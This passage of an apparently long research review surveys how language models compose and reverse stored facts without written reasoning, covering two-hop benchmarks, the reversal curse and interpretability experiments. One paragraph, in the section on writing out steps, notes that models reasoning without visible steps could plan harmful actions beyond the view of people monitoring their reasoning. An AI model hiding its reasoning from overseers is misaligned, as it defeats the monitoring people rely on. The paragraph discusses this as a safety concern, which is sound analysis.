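Balesni and colleagues considered whether the models failed because they had stored the two facts in the wrong order, with the first in a higher layer than the second. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and a model limited only by this problem should answer about half the questions correctly. Chance-level performance suggests another obstacle. The researchers then trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed. They also rewarded it for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer, but what it learned about the bridges in its training questions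 didn't carry over to new ones.

Fu and colleagues' later results suggest why the correct order wasn't enough. Even if the second fact is in the right layers, the model can't use it when the bridge entity reaches those layers in a form they can't process. Balesni and colleagues had already suspected this. In training, the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output and, separately, to use it as an input, and nothing guarantees that the two representations match.

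The models did better when the two facts had appeared in the same training document. Success in that case is weaker evidence of composition, because training can link Russ directly to Showing. The models also did better when both facts were in the prompt, where they can use attention to find the facts instead of recalling them from the weights.

The most informative success combined a new fact with an old one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. She is fictional, so the training text couldn't have contained the answer. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model knew more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing anything out, roughly a third of what its knowledge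 would have allowed.

This surprised Balesni and colleagues, who couldn't explain it, but Zhang and colleagues' distinction might. A fact that the model learned from ordinary text, such as who created Scala, has probably served as the second step in other combinations, so it is already practised. A new fact about Hay's birthplace is isolated. The model would then be combining an isolated first fact with a practised second one, which also worked in the small model. If this explanation is right, combining an old first fact with a new second one should fail much more often.

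### How well the newest models do

Scores on real facts mean little unless researchers exclude answers that a model could have memorized. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still scored 80% when the bridge entity, which links the two facts, was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. For example, to name the host of the Summer Olympics in the year an actor was born, a model has to recall the actor's birth year.

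For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that join facts people would not normally put together. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The answers vary enough across questions that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%.

Some models did much better with *filler*, meaningless tokens after the question that here counted from 1 to 300. These are the accuracies in per cent:

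| Model | 2 hops | 2 hops with filler | 3 hops | 3 hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4 outperformed the newer Opus 4.5.

The Gemini figures could be wrong because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt discouraged it with examples and by starting the answer for the model, and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The 20-token output limit left little room for hidden reasoning, and the near-chance scores on four-hop questions are further evidence against it.

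It is unclear why filler helps. The extra tokens may let the model look up more things in parallel. They don't let it start again from its lowest layer, because each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, even at earlier tokens. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler did.

Another comparison shows that the difficulty lies mainly in using one result to look up the next. Greenblatt asked each model for the sum of two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. Both lookups can happen at the same time, and Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these questions right. In a second version, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, so the last lookup couldn't begin until the model had the sum. Opus 4.5's accuracy fell to 7.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 89.0% to 36.0%.

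Following a chain of facts also seems easier than recalling the facts in it. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. But with the tables available, each hop only requires matching a string, so the task is much simpler.

Greenblatt published these results in January 2026, and later models do better. In *Think Fast* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 50% on chains of five and six hops, though these scores are normalized and can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's percentages. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers used special prompts and restrictions on the output to stop the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

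*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better at multi-hop questions than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did well on some of the selected problems and badly on others. Sol did badly on all of them, so the selection gives an idea of what Astra can do but can't measure the average improvement.

None of these tests on frontier models checked the model's internal representations for the bridge entity. They show that latent composition has improved, but not whether the newest models store facts at more depths, represent bridge entities in a more usable form, or use some other method. Outsiders also can't check what was in the companies' training data. Greenblatt's unusual combinations of facts make memorized answers unlikely, but only tests with invented facts can rule them out.

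### What writing out the step changes

When a model writes "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in", the bridge entity becomes part of the text, and the model processes "Hay" from the first layer upwards. This removes both obstacles found in the small models. The lower layers, where the model may have stored Hay's birthplace, can now process "Hay", and they receive it as an ordinary token vector. The two-hop question has become two single-fact questions of the kind training prepared the model to answer.

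Models are much more accurate when they write out the steps. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, models went from chance to high accuracy on the same invented facts. On Greenblatt's questions, Opus 4.5 got 96.8% right with written reasoning, including more than 95% of the four-hop questions, which no model could reliably answer without it.

The looped designs imitate parts of this process. Running the layers again gives the model a second chance to look up a fact, and DiscoLoop's correction resembles writing the bridge entity down and reading it back, without producing text. Written reasoning is more flexible because the model can write as many steps as a problem needs. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, fixed the number of passes in advance. Balesni and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) that letting a transformer write intermediate tokens expands the class of problems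 it can solve.

Success with written steps is therefore evidence that a model can compose facts by a rule. But part of the computation takes place in the text, so this success doesn't show that any circuit inside the model connects the two facts directly. The written steps may also leave out part of what the model computes. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside its two-step route through Texas, and an explanation that mentioned only Texas would have omitted the shortcut.

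This matters to people who want to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning. If models had to write out every intermediate step, it would be hard for them to plan something harmful without leaving a record. Rising scores on questions that models answer without writing out the steps weaken that assurance, but trivia questions are a poor measure of how much. Balesni and colleagues point out that the facts a model would need for such a plan may already be in its prompt. The models they tested did better at combining facts given in the prompt than at combining two facts recalled from training.

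## Does internal structure explain inferences the training text never states?

Internal structure explains some of these inferences and some surprising failures. A model can draw conclusions from a new fact if it already has circuits that can find the fact and process it further. Without them, it may recall the fact perfectly but be unable to use it for anything else.

*Out-of-context reasoning* means drawing a conclusion from facts that appeared in training but not in the prompt, without writing out any steps. Two-hop questions are one test of it. Researchers have also tested whether models can reverse a statement, which looks simpler, and whether they can work out a fact from many scattered hints, which looks harder.

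### Facts that work in only one direction

If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", then the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models fail to make this step. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 wordings. Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to teach the model that such facts are reversible. These are the results for the largest version of GPT-3:

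| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model had learned a fact with the name first, prompting it with the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. The same pattern appeared with a smaller GPT-3, with Llama 7B and with a much larger dataset. The models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so they don't lack the logic to do it.

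Real facts seem to show the same gap. GPT-4 named celebrities' parents 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know which orders GPT-4's training text contained, and training may have taught GPT-4 to avoid questions about individuals. But Llama models without such training also did much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

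Part of the explanation is that models learn to predict text from left to right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer. Its weights can be pictured as a table with one block that maps names to descriptions and another that maps descriptions to names. Training only on the first direction fills the first block and leaves the second at zero. Given a description, the model then scores the correct name no higher than any other, which matches what Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3.

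Other kinds of training reduce the problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-token training, which left reversal accuracy near zero, with two methods that hide parts of a sentence. BERT-Large, which learns to fill in the gaps, correctly reversed 86.4% of facts about fictional celebrities and 60.2% of comparisons between nonsense words. Gemma 3 4B, trained to write out each full sentence after seeing a copy with gaps, reached 45.0% and 16.7% respectively.

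Accuracy fell to 0% for both models when, during training, the researchers never hid the name that answers the reverse question. To fill the gap in "___ is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", a model must predict the name from the description, as it must to answer the reverse question. The successful models had therefore been trained on the prediction that the test required, so their success is weak evidence of inference.

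Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether models store a fact once and use it in both directions. They compared the MLP activations for a fact and its reverse at the point where the model has to answer, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between two unrelated facts. They conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

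That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The model is about to produce a description in one case and a name in the other, so its activations might differ even if both answers came from the same stored fact. A better test would be to change the fact in one direction and then ask about it in the other.

### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that each gave the distance between "City 50337" and a known city at least 2,000 km away. Each distance places the unnamed city somewhere on a circle around the known one, and three such circles usually meet at a single point. Together the documents imply that City 50337 is Paris, though no single document is enough to show it.

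The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people commonly ate there, although the training documents contained no such questions. GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. Unlike with reversal, GPT-3.5 did substantially worse when the same information was in the prompt than when it had been trained on it.

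Only the name "City 50337" was new. GPT-3.5's training data probably already included many distances between Paris and other cities, so the model might have recognized those numbers instead of inferring a location.

In another task, the researchers fine-tuned models on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as *x* + 14 or 3*x* + 2. GPT-3.5 could often define the function correctly in Python, and it could also invert the function or combine it with others. But it was unreliable, and it failed to learn some functions at all.

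In a discussion of the work on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that a pretrained model can already represent an idea like "subtract 176" and put it into words. Each training example would slightly strengthen the link between the function's name and this existing representation, until the name alone activates it. Circuits from pretraining would then produce the description.

This explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that a model that predicts a function's values well should also define the function well. One of the researchers tested this across models and functions, using inputs outside the training range, and found a correlation of only about 0.16 between prediction and definition accuracy. One model predicted 82% of such values correctly for 1.75*x*, but its attempted definitions included *x* × 2, *x* × 3.5 and *x* × 15.72. Its predictions and definitions therefore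 don't seem to depend on one shared representation of the function, at least not in a simple way.

### Which facts can a model build on?

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested whether a model's internal structure before fine-tuning predicts what it can infer afterwards. They took facts the model might already know, such as which continent a place is in, and randomly assigned an animal to each answer, such as a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on sentences about an imaginary book in which the emblem of Italy shows a crab. These sentences never mentioned continents. Finally, they asked about places absent from the fine-tuning data, such as Munich. To answer "crab", the model has to use something that Munich and Italy have in common.

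They did this with 70 relations in 11 open models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. For each relation, they measured two things before fine-tuning:

- *Recall* is how often the model gives the original answer, such as "Europe" for Paris.
- *Linear readability* is how accurately a linear probe can find that answer in the model's vector for the place name.

Within each model, linear readability correlated with accuracy on the new places at 0.87 to 0.92, and still at 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how common the names are in text. Recall correlated with accuracy at 0.63 to 0.74 on its own, and at 0.40 to 0.58 after they controlled for readability. A model can therefore recall a fact that does not support new learning. Mehri and Schütze call such facts *inert*, and the ones that do support new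 learning *active*.

The models' mistakes support this explanation. If a fine-tuned model answered "zebra" for Munich, the researchers translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the probe's top three answers. The wrong answer was in the probe's top three for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. It was in the original model's own top three for 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

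Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, by contrast, found that the accuracy of syntax probes did not clearly predict how well models handled grammar. But the probe and the fine-tuned model here had very similar tasks, since both had to sort the same places into the same groups. If the vectors for European places already form a tight cluster, either can attach a label to it. The model could then get from Munich to "crab" without using the concept of Europe as a step. To show that readability causes the generalization, researchers would need to change how readable a relation is and then repeat the fine-tuning.

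### How pretraining prepares a model for new facts

Experiments with invented biographies show that a language model can memorize facts and still fail almost completely to answer questions about them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorized biographies of 100,000 people with more than 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact. Fine-tuning then taught it to answer questions about half of these people. Its accuracy on questions about the other half was close to zero, even if it had seen each biography 1,350 times. Varying the biographies during pretraining, for example by rewording them, improved the results.

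*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) shows that fine-tuning can make a one-layer model's stored facts usable without covering every fact, as long as it covers enough of the ways the pretraining text expressed such facts. Otherwise, the model can fail to retrieve stored facts when asked new questions.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, proposed a mechanism for how a model uses a new fact. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and someone asks what language people speak in John Doe's city. According to their theory, three groups of components work together:

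- *Upstream* components read the question and produce a representation of John Doe.
- *Informative* components contain the new fact and turn "John Doe" into "Tokyo".
- *Downstream* components already know about Tokyo and turn it into "Japanese".

They defined each role by an intervention. To test whether a component is informative, for example, they give it its fine-tuned weights while every other component keeps its original ones. Its score is

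*R(this component's new weights) − R(original weights)*,

where *R* measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer. To make this practical for a whole model, they used a linear approximation of these scores.

In the open model OLMo-7B, the informative components for this kind of question were mostly MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the person's name. When the new fact came second in the chain, as in "the mayor of London is John Doe", the informative components were in the late layers at the last token. Fine-tuning stores the fact in both places because how people will use it isn't known during training.

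Feng and colleagues checked this by freezing some of the layers during fine-tuning. The table shows the average rank of the correct answer among the possible answers, where 0 is best:

| Layers frozen | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts themselves perfectly with either group of layers frozen, but it could use them in only one of the two ways. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why their small model failed when the second fact had appeared only by itself. OLMo-7B did somewhat worse when the new fact came second but did not fail, perhaps because fine-tuning also changed the late layers. (Ranking the right answer highly is also easier than producing it.)

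*Dynamic Weight Grafting* also reports two routes for retrieving a fact learned in fine-tuning. A model can add the information while it processes a person's name, or recall it at the last token, just before it answers. Either route is enough in some cases, but others require both.

### Learning to use a fact before learning the fact

Feng and colleagues suggest that these components form when training text states a consequence of a fact the model has already learned. The model can memorize the consequence or learn to derive it from that fact. If it learns the derivation, the same components will later work for new facts.

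This theory predicts that the order of the training data matters. To test this, the researchers gave each city an animal and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If "John Doe dax Tokyo" is true and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe wug the tiger" is also true. They trained models on both kinds of statement in different orders, then trained them on "dax" facts about new people and tested them on the matching "wug" statements.

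Models trained on all the consequences before the facts did much worse than models trained on the facts first or on a mixture of the two, although every model had learned its training statements. The consequences-first models still improved slightly, so Feng and colleagues suspect that an unknown mechanism also contributes. They found that order had the same effect in versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

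The researchers also tried to transfer the new ability from one model to another:

1. They trained OLMo-7B on the "dax" facts, and then on the "wug" consequences. The change in its weights during the second stage should contain the components that turn Tokyo into the tiger.
2. They trained a fresh copy on "dax" facts that gave the same people different cities.
3. They added the change in weights from the first model to this copy.

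After the transfer, the average rank of the animal for the person's new city improved from 9.13 to 1.13. If the change contained only memorized pairs, such as John Doe and the tiger, the copy should have given each person's old animal. In a control, the researchers transferred weights from a model that had learned the consequences without the facts, and the rank was 8.38. The main transfer also carried over some of the old pairs, so the model had partly memorized them.

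This is the best evidence here that a reusable part explains an inference, because the researchers moved the part and it worked with new facts. However, "part" is a loose term for a change spread over the whole network. The experiment also used fine-tuning to imitate pretraining, and out-of-context reasoning often appeared only at certain learning rates.

On this theory, training GPT-3 on facts in both orders might have taught it a general way to reverse facts, but in Berglund and colleagues' experiment it did not. The difference may lie in how a model looks up a fact. In the Tokyo example, the question contains "John Doe", which the model needs in order to retrieve "Tokyo". A question about "Abyssal Melodies" doesn't contain "Uriah Hawthorne", so it can't trigger a fact that the model has stored under his name, and later components don't receive that fact.

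### A subnetwork that only partly follows the rules

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, asked whether a model that handles new sentence structures does so by combining familiar parts according to a rule. They trained a small transformer from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical notation. The training sentences used phrases such as "on the table" only to describe direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The test sentences used such phrases to describe indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

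They then searched the trained network for a subnetwork that did better on the new structures, learning a mask that kept about 50% to 70% of the weights in each layer. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Japanese, full model | Japanese, subnetwork | Logic, full model | Logic, subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 47.0 | 91.4 | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Subjects | 0.0 | 57.0 | 0.1 | 12.4 |

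The full model was nearly perfect on familiar structures. The researchers trained the masks on sentences with the new structures, so the subnetworks' scores don't show what the model could do unaided. They chose a method that previous work had found unlikely to learn a task by itself, but they report no control with random weights like the one Lepori and colleagues used.

To find out how the subnetworks worked, Kumon and Yanaka erased information about sentence structure, layer by layer, until a linear probe could no longer recover it. Erasing all information about phrase boundaries reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the subnetworks depended on syntax. But when they erased only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects, accuracy on those sentences fell much less. They argue that a fully compositional solution would have failed completely, and conclude that the subnetwork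 partly relies on some other method. The subnetwork learned this method early in training, while the part that depends on syntax continued to improve.

For phrases that describe subjects, erasing the relevant information hurt performance almost as much as erasing all phrase boundaries. The subnetwork therefore seems to have used the structure when it got these sentences right. Erasing information about direct objects improved its accuracy considerably, which suggests that it had learned to associate such phrases too narrowly with direct objects.

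The training data affected which method the full model used. When Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences in which relative clauses described indirect objects, accuracy rose sharply, and most of the gain disappeared when they erased the corresponding syntactic information. The related examples apparently helped the model learn something closer to a rule. The model was very small, and its sentences came from an artificial grammar, so large models may use the two methods in different proportions.

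### Narrow rules and disordered representations

If a subnetwork can be 91% accurate while only partly following a rule, success on new examples doesn't prove that a model has an orderly mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules. One rule might favour only totals in the nineties, and another only odd totals.

The addition features that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku partly fit the description of a collection of narrow rules. But the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also a reusable part, since it applies to every sum of that form. The narrow-rule and reusable-part accounts therefore differ mainly in how much each part covers and whether the parts combine reliably. A model that relies on narrow rules should make errors on problems where too few of them apply.

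Kumar and colleagues objected more broadly in 2025 that a network can produce good outputs from disordered internal representations. Something similar happened with the model that could recite memorized biographies but not answer questions about them, and with the model that predicted values of 1.75*x* well but couldn't define the function. Testing only recitation or only prediction would have missed the problem.

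As with two-hop questions, the training text may have contained the answer, in which case the model has made no inference. Kumon and Yanaka trained their model from scratch because ordinary text contains the sentence structures they wanted to be new to the model. Using invented facts keeps the answer out of the training text, but not the pattern behind it. No document states what language John Doe's neighbours speak, but a pretrained model has been trained on text about many people in Tokyo and the language they use.

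### Changing one shared part

An intervention could distinguish between these explanations. If several inferences depend on one shared part, changing that part should change all of them and nothing else. Suppose a model has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and researchers replace Tokyo with Paris in the representation that later circuits use. The model should give French as the local language, France as the country and the euro as the currency. Its answers about his profession and about other people should stay the same. If the model relied on a collection of narrow rules, only some of the answers about his city would change. If its representations were disordered, unrelated answers would change too.

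*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports a test close to this one on Gemma 2 27B. Given a prompt such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," the model has to continue with "Ottawa". The prompt never mentions countries, but the model can use the country to get from each city to the capital. Other prompts replace the cities with universities or landmarks, or the capitals with countries' telephone codes.

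The researchers took the output of one pair of attention heads from a prompt about universities and telephone codes and copied it into a prompt about cities and capitals. If these heads carry only the country, the model should name the capital of the country from the first prompt, not its telephone code. That capital became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and was among its top ten at least 73% of the time. Without the intervention, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The same heads also had strong effects with other combinations of questions. Gemma 2 2B, which was much less accurate, had only a weak and noisy version of this circuit.

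So one small part of the model holds the information about the country that is used to answer several kinds of question. But most of the facts were well known, so the training text may have stated many of the answers. A complete test would use newly taught facts and check that answers unrelated to the country stayed the same.

Even a model with a shared structure could fail this test if it stores a fact more than once. Feng and colleagues found new facts in both early and late layers, and each copy supported different inferences. Changing only the early copy of John Doe's city might therefore change the language the model gives for his neighbours but not its answer to "Who lives in Tokyo?", particularly if the model stores the link from person to city separately from the link from city to person. Researchers would have to find and change every copy before treating an unchanged answer as evidence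 against a shared structure.
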